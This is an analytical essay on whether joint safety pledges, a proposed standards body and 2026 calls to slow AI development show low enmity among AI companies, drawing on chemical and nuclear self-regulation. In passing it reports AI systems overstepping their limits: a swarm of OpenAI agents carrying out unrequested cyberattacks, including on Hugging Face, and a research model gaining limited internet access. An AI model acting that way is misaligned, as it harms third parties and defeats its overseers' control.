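Companies recover the cost of a shared standard for AI agents because customers want products that work together. Safety rules, by contrast, cost money and slow products down. Yet competitors in many industries have written safety rules together and promised to obey them, a practice called self-regulation.

One reason companies offer a joint pledge is to forestall stricter law. Suppose a proposed law would cost each company 10 and has a 50% chance of passing, so each company expects to lose 5. If a joint code costs each company 2 and cuts the chance of the law to 20%, the expected loss falls to 4, made up of 2 for the code and 2 for the remaining risk of the law. The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett reported in 2000 that toxic emissions had fallen further in American states with more members of environmental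 groups. This is consistent with companies cleaning up most where they most fear regulation.

If the public can't tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, an accident at one plant damages every company's reputation. Each company then has a selfish reason to want its rivals to be careful.

Neither reason requires goodwill. In the example, a company that wants its rivals to go bankrupt still saves 1 by adopting the code. It would save more if its rivals adopted the code and it didn't, so the outcome depends heavily on whether anyone can make the members keep their word.

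### Responsible Care

In December 1984, toxic gas leaking from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, but the disaster turned public opinion against the whole chemical industry. Canadian producers responded with a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade group, adopted it in 1988 and required every member to take part.

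Members promised to follow principles and detailed codes on matters such as preventing pollution and handling chemicals safely. But in the early years the association did not require outside audits and expelled nobody for breaking the codes.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions* (2000). They used the US government's register of toxic emissions to follow 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. The facilities belonged to about 1,500 companies, some in the programme and some not. They weighted each facility's emissions by toxicity, because some chemicals are much more harmful than others, and compared the total with the amount expected for a facility of that size and line of business. They then tested whether members' facilities improved faster than those of other companies.

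King and Lenox found no evidence that joining sped up improvement, and some evidence that members improved more slowly than non-members. Members' emissions fell, which the industry advertised, but non-members' emissions fell too. Companies whose facilities were dirtier than others in the same type of business were also more likely to be members.

In a later study, published in 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that the programme raised members' toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside it. Their estimate adjusts for the fact that companies chose whether to join.

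Responsible Care seems to have worked better at protecting the industry's reputation, at least among investors. Michael Barnett and King reported in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company used to hurt the share prices of others, and that this harm shrank after the programme began.

In 1988, a company with no interest in safety would have joined, because membership improved its image and nobody checked its conduct. Such a company had more to gain from the label than a clean company did. An observer who treated membership as a sign of good intentions would have been slightly worse off than one who ignored it.

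### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators had faced a similar crisis five years before Bhopal, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. By the end of that year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards and inspect every plant.

INPO's inspection teams included experienced staff from other operators, who were hard to fool. The institute graded each plant and kept the grades from the public, but its president revealed them at an annual meeting of the chief executives, so those with bad plants were identified in front of their peers. The grades also affected what operators paid for insurance, and the industry's own insurer required operators to belong to INPO.

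INPO had the backing of a federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which could close a plant. In March 1987, the Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had been complaining about the plant's management for years. After the shutdown, it wrote to the owner's board that the company's approach to running reactors had not changed and was unlikely to, and the two top executives soon left. Joseph Rees, who tells this story in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, thinks INPO depended on the Commission's power even though INPO did much of the work itself.

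Unplanned shutdowns per reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO can't be credited with all of the improvement, but its record is clearly better than that of early Responsible Care.

A hostile operator would have joined INPO too, since insurance depended on membership and it could hardly have run a reactor uninsured. Membership was therefore good evidence of how an operator would behave, but not of its motives.

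Another reason INPO is an imperfect model for AI developers is that most American electricity companies had a local monopoly in the 1980s. An operator lost no customers by telling a neighbouring company how to avoid an accident. AI developers compete for the same customers and staff, so they have far more to lose by helping one another.

### Promises to the White House and in Seoul

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities before release, let outsiders report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, and protect their unreleased model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

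The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues, which is unusually direct evidence that they were addressing the government. The pledge didn't entirely forestall regulation. President Biden's administration was already preparing an executive order on AI, and the order it issued that October required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

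Five days after the ceremony, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for research and shared practices on the safety of frontier models, the most capable AI models. One of the White House commitments was to set up or join a forum for developing shared safety standards, so the four companies were doing what they had just promised the president, although the announcement looked like a spontaneous agreement between competitors.

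A company hostile to its rivals would have had little reason to stay away from either event. The leading developers were already testing their models, and a company that refused to take part would have stood out while its competitors appeared with the president. The forum's founding is therefore poor evidence that the companies already trusted one another, though the forum might have helped them to do so once it was running.

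In a 2025 study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani examined whether the companies had kept their promises. They turned the eight commitments into detailed criteria and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

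The companies were probably less careless than the zeros suggest. A company hostile to its rivals has a strong reason to stop them from stealing its weights, regardless of what it pledged to the White House, but much less reason to publish how it does so. A low score on this item is therefore more likely to reflect nondisclosure than neglect, though some companies may have been guilty of both. Nondisclosure still matters, because a pledge constrains a company only if others can notice a breach. Wang and her colleagues recommended that future commitments require companies to disclose how they are meeting them, in a form that others can verify.

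In May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise at a summit in Seoul organised by the British and South Korean governments. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them.

The deadline had some effect. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written during the Paris summit, lists new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42, and an updated one from Google DeepMind. Wildeford took these as a sign that the industry was serious. They show at least that companies will produce a document when governments set a deadline and everyone can see who misses it.

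Holding back a dangerous model would be a much harder test, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. A hostile company could sign, publish a framework on time and set its thresholds so high that they would never constrain it. OpenAI's old promise to stop competing had the same weakness.

Wildeford gives two reasons to think voluntary commitments can still have some force. If most companies in an industry adopt a practice, courts may treat it as the standard of reasonable care, and a company that ignores it may lose a negligence case. Governments and the public may also punish backsliding, but only if they are paying attention. He uses Google as an example of what happens when they aren't. In 2018, after its employees protested against a military project, Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It later dismissed employees who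 protested against another government contract. In 2025 it cited competition among its reasons for dropping the promise, which the employees who had won it could no longer enforce.

### The pledges of late 2026

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an initiative of the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Google and Meta didn't sign. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

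A few weeks later, Google did sign the Dumfries House Principles, as did Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. The principles grew out of a meeting King Charles held at Dumfries House in Scotland. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, a British foundation drafted the ten principles, which include keeping humans in control and making AI "safe, honest and transparent by design". It is unclear whether they are binding.

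The signatures on the Dumfries House Principles are almost no evidence of how the companies regard their rivals, because even a very hostile company would probably promise to be honest if the king asked. Google's absence from the Paris Call is also weak evidence of hostility. Google had recently backed much stricter rules in the United States, so its reasons may have had more to do with France than with OpenAI.

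### A proposal for a standards body

In June 2026, the Trump administration froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI then agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners vetted by the government. There was no established procedure for either case. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called the crackdown "a bit of a wake-up call" in an interview for the Axios article *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

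On 14 July, the day the interview appeared, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded organisation that regulates American stockbrokers and is overseen by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

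Under his plan, AI companies would provide most of the money, and the board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Developers of frontier models would at first voluntarily submit them for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models might have to pass them before release in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger became serious enough. Less capable models, such as those of most start-ups, would be exempt.

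Every large developer had a selfish reason to like the 30-day test, and it had little to do with hostility towards rivals. After June, each knew that the government could freeze its best product without warning, and a predictable test is much better for business than that risk.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three company leaders' proposals for a regulator. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted a federal agency with the power from the outset to block a model's release, much as the aviation authority can ground an aircraft. Sam Altman favoured an international forum led by the United States, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Hassabis's proposal was less strict at the start than Amodei's, which made it easier for a reluctant company to accept.

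Axios reports that Hassabis spent months briefing the heads of other labs, the Trump administration and European officials before he published anything, and that he believed the other lab leaders broadly agreed with him. So the plan was aimed at rivals as well as the public. But he needed rivals to support a proposal to the government, and a person can build that kind of coalition with competitors he doesn't trust.

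### Who supported it and who stopped it

The public reaction was warm. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the idea and that Altman called it "thoughtful". Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with all three labs, called it "a thoughtful framework overall" and a good starting point for discussion. The White House was soon considering its own version, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop and the Securities and Exchange Commission would oversee.

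A draft executive order then circulated inside the administration and stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had called Trump during the week of 17 August to object to the proposed regulator, according to a Politico report cited by The Next Web. 정 (2026), in *젠슨황·머스크, AI 빅3 주도 '민간 감독 기구' 설립 무산시켜*, a Korean summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also took their concerns to Trump. The three feared that the body would concentrate influence in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and objected to how it would be set up and run. The administration did not pursue the plan after that.

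In July, Musk praised the framework in public, where praise carried no risk and made him look responsible. In private, he argued against it to the one person who could put it into effect. He may have changed his mind, or liked the general idea but not the details, and "a good starting point" is a fairly guarded endorsement. But anyone who had counted him as a supporter in July would have made a serious mistake.

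The opposition is no better as evidence of enmity. Meta and xAI would have had to live with standards shaped largely by the three companies ahead of them, and Nvidia sells more chips when AI companies race. Each could have opposed the body without any ill will. (Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had also persuaded the White House to shelve an earlier and milder order on AI oversight in May, which OpenAI supported, according to Semafor.)

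On 29 September, less than two weeks after the Wall Street Journal's report, Trump hosted the companies at the White House and published a set of voluntary commitments. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The heads of three of these companies had helped to prevent the creation of a regulator, which the other three companies had wanted. The commitments centre on internal controls and independent audits. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, takes them to mean that the United States will stick to self-regulation.

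The six companies split over the regulator because three expected to gain influence from it and three expected to lose influence. They acted alike on the pledge because it had the president's backing and required little of them. Game theorists call the first pattern separating and the second pooling. In December, the administration's AI task force added deadlines. The companies are to have safety teams and outside evaluators by the end of that month, and internal controls and independent review committees by 31 January 2027. LaCasse notes that nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a deadline.

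### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

While the executive order was stalling, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing how to proceed without it. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* dates the talks to before 12 September, when Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down. On 15 September, OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed at a Washington briefing that the three companies had been working together on safety for several weeks.

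Lehane's other remarks, reported in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), make it fairly clear that he was addressing lawmakers. He was in the city to meet members of Congress. He named bills that OpenAI liked and offered to support bipartisan measures on catastrophic risk, "whatever we can get through". He saw no need for an antitrust exemption. He cited the airlines as a precedent for competitors helping one another with safety. Airlines do have a good record of sharing safety information, but their shared fare database shows that competitors can also share information for other purposes.

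Supporting a law can be a costly signal, but in September 2026 it cost companies little because a law was unlikely to pass soon. Congress was about to leave until after the November elections, and Trump was calling fears about AI a hoax. If a strict law would cost a careful company 1 and a careless one 20, and a company's support raises the chance of its passing from 5% to 6%, the careless company expects to lose only 0.2 by supporting it. It will therefore support the law if the gain in public goodwill is worth more than that. If the same support raised the chance from 40% to 60%, the expected loss would be 4, and the careless company would think hard before speaking up.

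Altman spoke at a conference in San Francisco on the same day as Lehane. He said it was great for the industry to come together and "make sure we have enough time to do this safely". According to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026), he added that people get very scared at any suggestion that some companies might not do the right thing. His concern was the public's fear of the companies, which is a good reason to cooperate but is separate from what the companies think of one another.

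Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would found a body on their own, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

李 gives a fuller account of that report in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese business news site. According to 李, after the executive order stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. If that is right, their agreement is almost no evidence that they had grown friendlier, because the government had asked for it and had made it the next step towards something all three wanted.

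The working group planned four main functions for the Authority:

- supporting tests by outside organisations before companies deploy their models
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- accrediting independent auditors

The group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. A government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already does some testing, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up. The group had also discussed possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and, as a scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, who runs the independent evaluator METR. It had not yet approached all the candidates.

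The third function implies that the companies' earlier promises weren't very precise, since they need a new organisation to work out what those promises require. The Frontier Model Forum has also been working on shared safety practices since 2023. Someone who had worked with the Forum was sceptical of the new plan and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by creating another institution.

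### Companies outside the Authority

The founders did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or most open-source developers, though their models could qualify later. The Authority would decide which models count as frontier models, and nobody had settled who could become a member.

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, had already accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to letting the largest companies write them. Rules can favor the companies that write them. Suppose the Authority costs each founder 2 a year but hampers smaller competitors enough that each founder gains 3 in extra sales. Each founder comes out ahead by 1, even if its opinion of the other two hasn't improved. The joint act would then be hostile to the smaller competitors rather than to the companies that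 signed it.

Some evidence counts against the charge. Hassabis's proposal exempted weaker models, and a body that tests its three founders but not Meta seems poorly suited to holding Meta back. But the founders could tighten the definition of a frontier model later, and customers might start to ask for the Authority's approval even where no rule required it. Hassabis told Axios that being designated a frontier developer would be a "prestige kind of asset".

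The change from a federal body to a private one also removed most of what would have made joining burdensome. American stockbrokers can't leave FINRA and carry on trading, and even so, FINRA has often been lenient. Kahn describes an analysis of the first year in which FINRA could label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". It labelled none, although the analysts found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. The Authority would start without even that power. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that its founders have not set out how it would enforce anything. On enforcement, it looks more like Responsible Care in 1988 than like INPO, which had an insurer and a federal regulator behind it.

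The founders could still make it more demanding. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy write about the federal version, but two of their suggestions apply just as well to a private body. They want companies to commit money for several years and to tie it to guaranteed access to their models, including unreleased ones, so that a company can't quietly withdraw either. They also want neutral funders, rather than AI companies, to pay for deciding what counts as safe.

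Joining would be much more informative if it guaranteed evaluators access. Companies now let evaluators in one release at a time and on their own terms. Permanent inspectors would be a serious nuisance to a company that secretly planned to race ahead, much as the American seismometers in Kazakhstan would have been to a Soviet government that was secretly testing nuclear weapons.

### Would common rules remove a reason to race?

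The companies have a serious argument for acting together, whether or not they like each other. Hassabis describes the industry as being in an extremely intense race in which progress outstrips understanding. A company that slows down alone to be careful may lose. Wildeford calls this a prisoner's dilemma because everyone is better off if all the companies are careful, but each is tempted to cut corners while the others are careful. A rule that applied to all of them would let each company take precautions without falling behind.

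The race model of Armstrong and colleagues shows how strong this argument is. In the earlier example of two teams with a maximum capability µ of 0.5, neither of which knows who is ahead, only a quarter of races end safely when enmity, e, is 1. Each team wins half of those safe races and gets nothing from any other race, so its expected payoff is 0.125. If an inspector forced both teams to take full precautions, every race would end safely and each team's expected payoff would be 0.5.

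| Enmity (e) | Safety level without a rule | Expected payoff without a rule | Expected payoff with an enforced rule | Gain from the rule | Would it obey an unenforced rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.375 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.375 | No |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | Yes |

A team with the highest possible enmity gains as much from the rule as a team with half that enmity. A team with low enmity gains nothing, because both teams would have been fully careful anyway. In this model, support for common rules therefore suggests, if anything, that the companies expect to behave badly without them, not that their enmity is low.

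The last column shows why enforcement matters so much. If both teams have promised full safety, a team with enmity e that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε gains 2εe from extra wins and loses 0.5ε from the added risk of disaster. It will therefore break the promise if e is above 0.25.

Real AI companies know something about who is ahead, and one that was sure of its lead might not want the rule. Still, in the model, a rival can learn more from a company's conduct than from its signature. A hostile company will gladly help found a standards body and will obey the rules while somebody enforces them. It behaves differently from a friendly one when a rule is burdensome and nobody would punish a breach.

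As of early December 2026, the three companies do not appear to have launched the Standards Authority, so it has no rules for them to follow or break.

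## The calls to slow AI development in 2026

The founders of the planned Standards Authority were also telling the public that AI development should slow down. A developer would give up far more by slowing down than by joining a standards body, so a call to slow down looks like better evidence of low enmity. How much better depends on what the companies asked for and whom they asked.

### Whom the texts addressed

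In June 2026 the Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the process by which AI systems help to build their own successors. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the essay's closing offer: "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other leading developers verifiably did the same.

This is the closest any text discussed here comes to an offer to rivals. But it is a forecast rather than a promise, and no rival could take it up because nobody could check that a developer had stopped. Anthropic also acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides, but left those rules unspecified.

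The offer suited a company in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, described Anthropic that September as winning the AI race. If every developer stops for a year and then restarts, the leader still leads, so even a leader with high enmity might welcome a verified pause. The same offer from a company in third place would be better evidence of low enmity, because that company would be giving up time it could use to catch up.

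On 28 July, employees of rival developers published a joint petition, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). That day, the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026) saved the list of signatories, which then had 1,134 entries. Of these signatories, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. The total soon passed 1,200.

The signatories asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in case a slowdown "ever becomes necessary", as Fortune (2026) put it. They didn't ask any company to slow down, or the government to slow anything down yet. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a personal comment. He wanted developers to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved, which is something a rival could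 act on, unlike the request in the statement he signed.

An employee's signature is weak evidence of the employer's position. Meta's chief scientist signed the petition, and about three weeks later Mark Zuckerberg called Trump to object to a regulator. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the petition as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but endorsing a request for someone else to act commits a company to very little.

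The petition is better evidence of what its signers believed. On launch day, 267 of the 1,134 were anonymous. Signing anonymously can't improve someone's public image, so these people presumably meant it. The petition also reached their employers, whether or not the organisers intended that, and a developer can't easily replace hundreds of worried researchers. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, partly in response to the employees' concerns. The petition was addressed to the government, but it may have affected the companies first.

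Dario Amodei, who had signed the petition, borrowed its title for an essay on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI was advancing much faster because AI was now helping to build it. He was also alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including on the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately, whatever others did.
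2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A rival could copy the first step the same day, yet Amodei called on governments to require others to match it. He addressed rivals more directly when he wrote that every frontier company should act as if the OpenAI incident had happened to it. He also said it would be a mistake to see the incident as one company's failure, and he mentioned similar incidents at Anthropic. A hostile author might have used the incident against OpenAI, so this is a sign of low enmity, but a small one, because his case for industry-wide rules depended on the whole industry sharing the problem.

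His sequel of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was mainly for lawmakers. It outlined a federal law and listed what Anthropic was already doing voluntarily.

| Text | Request | Addressee | What a rival could do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Institute essay, June | A pause that developers can verify | Other leading developers | Pause, if it could prove that it had |
| Employees' petition, July | Tools for pacing AI development | US government | Nothing directly |
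| Amodei's essay, September, step 1 | Embedded evaluators | Frontier companies and governments | Copy it immediately |
| Step 2 | Common standards and limits on speed | Companies in democracies and their governments | Discuss standards, but agree on limits only at legal risk |
| Step 3 | Coordination with authoritarian states | Governments | Nothing directly |
| Amodei's essay, November | A federal law | US lawmakers | Copy Anthropic's voluntary measures |

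### The legal risk of addressing rivals

A company that sincerely wanted its rivals to slow down would have had good reason to write to the government rather than to them. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons for them. Felstead recalls the case of a society of engineers that defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger public safety, an argument the Supreme Court rejected.

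A company that pauses by itself runs little legal risk, because it has made no agreement with its rivals. But the features that would make a joint pause work, such as firm commitments, inspections and penalties for cheating, would also help prove that an illegal agreement existed. In his September essay, Amodei therefore asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" safety talks between the companies (Yildirim 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). He wanted a narrow waiver from antitrust law.

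OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been talking for several weeks, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the public texts that the companies had nothing to say to one another. The choice to address the government is almost no evidence of enmity, because a company that only wanted publicity would have done the same.

Some critics doubted that the legal obstacle was serious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Miller, a lawyer, argued more mildly in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that the companies had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested. However, *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes Anthropic urging regulators to issue guidance on what kinds of safety coordination the law allows, so Amodei can't have invented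 the problem in September 2026 as an excuse for doing nothing.

On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow the improvement of their products. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paying subscribers as the people a slowdown might harm. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, and say the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They do not allege that the safety concerns are fake.

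This resembles the government's case against the airlines, but the public messages here are much vaguer. American Airlines gave Delta exact fares, routes and dates. Amodei's essay doesn't specify how much anyone should slow down, when, or with which models. The only commitment precise enough for a rival to match was the one on evaluators, which doesn't limit output. If the companies did agree on a slower pace, the terms are more likely to be in their private talks than in anything they published.

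### Nine hours of endorsements

According to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Amodei's essay appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington on 12 September. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, and Altman agreed at 12:30. Demis Hassabis followed at 7 p.m., saying that the direction was correct but the details needed work.

Musk's endorsement committed him to nothing. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic is also a major customer for his data-centre capacity. That gave him a commercial reason to be pleasant, although a serious slowdown could reduce how much capacity Anthropic needs to buy. If he expects to keep selling computing to Anthropic, he may also have a stake in its success, which would lower his enmity in the race model whatever he thinks of Amodei.

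According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Altman also said that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access and that pacing had been a primary topic inside the company in recent weeks. OpenAI is unlikely to have first considered letting outsiders work inside the company, and agreed to it, within two and a half hours. More likely, it had already discussed the idea, perhaps with Anthropic, or Altman made a promise whose details he could settle later.

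Three months earlier, *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters article in The Star, had described an "intense rivalry" between the two companies. Their sudden agreement could suggest that enmity had fallen, but it also came as outside pressure was rising. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning. Congressional elections were 51 days away, members were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to outlaw the most advanced systems. Under that pressure, even a company with high enmity would have had good reason to endorse a milder plan that same day.

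### Competing explanations

The companies say they are stuck in a race. The petition describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". The Anthropic Institute argued that a single company's pause would change who was in front without giving the world a way to deliberate. In 2023, tens of thousands of people signed an earlier open letter asking developers to pause training for six months, but no developer did.

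On this view, a company can race and ask the government to stop the race without contradicting itself. It could want this, as it could want common safety rules, however hostile it is to its rivals. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought Anthropic wanted favourable rules, and accused Amodei of making the case to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this strategy to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Anthropic had a commercial interest to protect. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf notes that it was boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. In late July it had also not signed an open letter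 on open-weights models, whose weights anyone can download. Willison reports that it instead called for a crackdown on rivals that train their models on the outputs of others, while denying that it had ever advocated a ban on open weights.

Amodei's proposals differ in whom they would hurt. A law requiring government tests before release would burden a small company more than one with a large testing staff. But in November he proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future ones. That would mainly hurt the leading company, because those behind could keep using their older models while they caught up. A leader that only wanted to protect its position would be unlikely to suggest it.

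David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down by themselves, as Berkowitz reported. If they didn't, Sacks wrote, their call would be "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. He was right that the companies could do some of this alone, but their failure to do so wouldn't prove either charge, because a company trapped in a race would probably fail to slow down too.

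Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be trapped or only seeking favourable rules. Suppose also that a trapped company would slow down alone with probability 0.3, and a rule-seeking one with probability 0.1. The observer's confidence that the company is trapped should rise from 50% to 75% if it slows down, but fall only to about 44% if it doesn't. By Sacks's own test, he would have learned much more from a company slowing down than from its failure to do so.

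Karpf's *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) complains that Amodei was very concerned but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO" (its first sale of shares to the public). Altman had just said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That was potentially more expensive than endorsing an essay, but companies postpone share sales for many reasons, and Altman had an obvious interest in giving a reason that made him look good.

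Chinese developers had good reason to read the essay differently. Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over authoritarian projects, chiefly Chinese ones. On the same day, Anthropic's public policy chief called for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China. A Chinese company could reasonably conclude that the Americans wanted to slow down only as far as they could while staying ahead, and to hold it back in the meantime. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed a planned hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents, but he still wanted to keep the export controls. Nothing in these texts suggests that the American companies' enmity towards Chinese developers had fallen, even if their enmity towards one another had.

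### What the companies did next

OpenAI had begun to slow some of its work before Amodei's essay. In August it said it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns. It then announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a later, broader pause. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had also shelved a model.

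| Date in 2026 | Act | Apparent prompt |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI slows work on Astra and announces a two-week pause of some training | Cybersecurity concerns, recent incidents and worried staff |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
| Late September | OpenAI shelves the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model fell short in safety tests |
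| 15 October | Anthropic announces that six METR staff have employee-like access | Amodei's promise in September |
| Mid-November | OpenAI announces agreements with four groups of embedded assessors | Altman's promise in September |
| 30 November | Anthropic reveals a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's pauses and its decision to shelve a model all have explanations that don't involve Anthropic. For example, a company that stops because its own model has reached the internet isn't reciprocating a rival's restraint. OpenAI still lost time and, in the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, presumably sales. Its actions are evidence that it sometimes puts caution ahead of speed, but a company with high enmity could do the same if it feared a disaster or a government crackdown.

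The releases did not stop either. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, within weeks of shelving its predecessor. That month it published figures for its models' pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

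Most of that acceleration came before the September promises, so it doesn't show that OpenAI broke them, but it helps show how little an 11-day pause amounts to. A company whose progress has sped up sevenfold would have to pause for six days in every seven to return to its old average pace.

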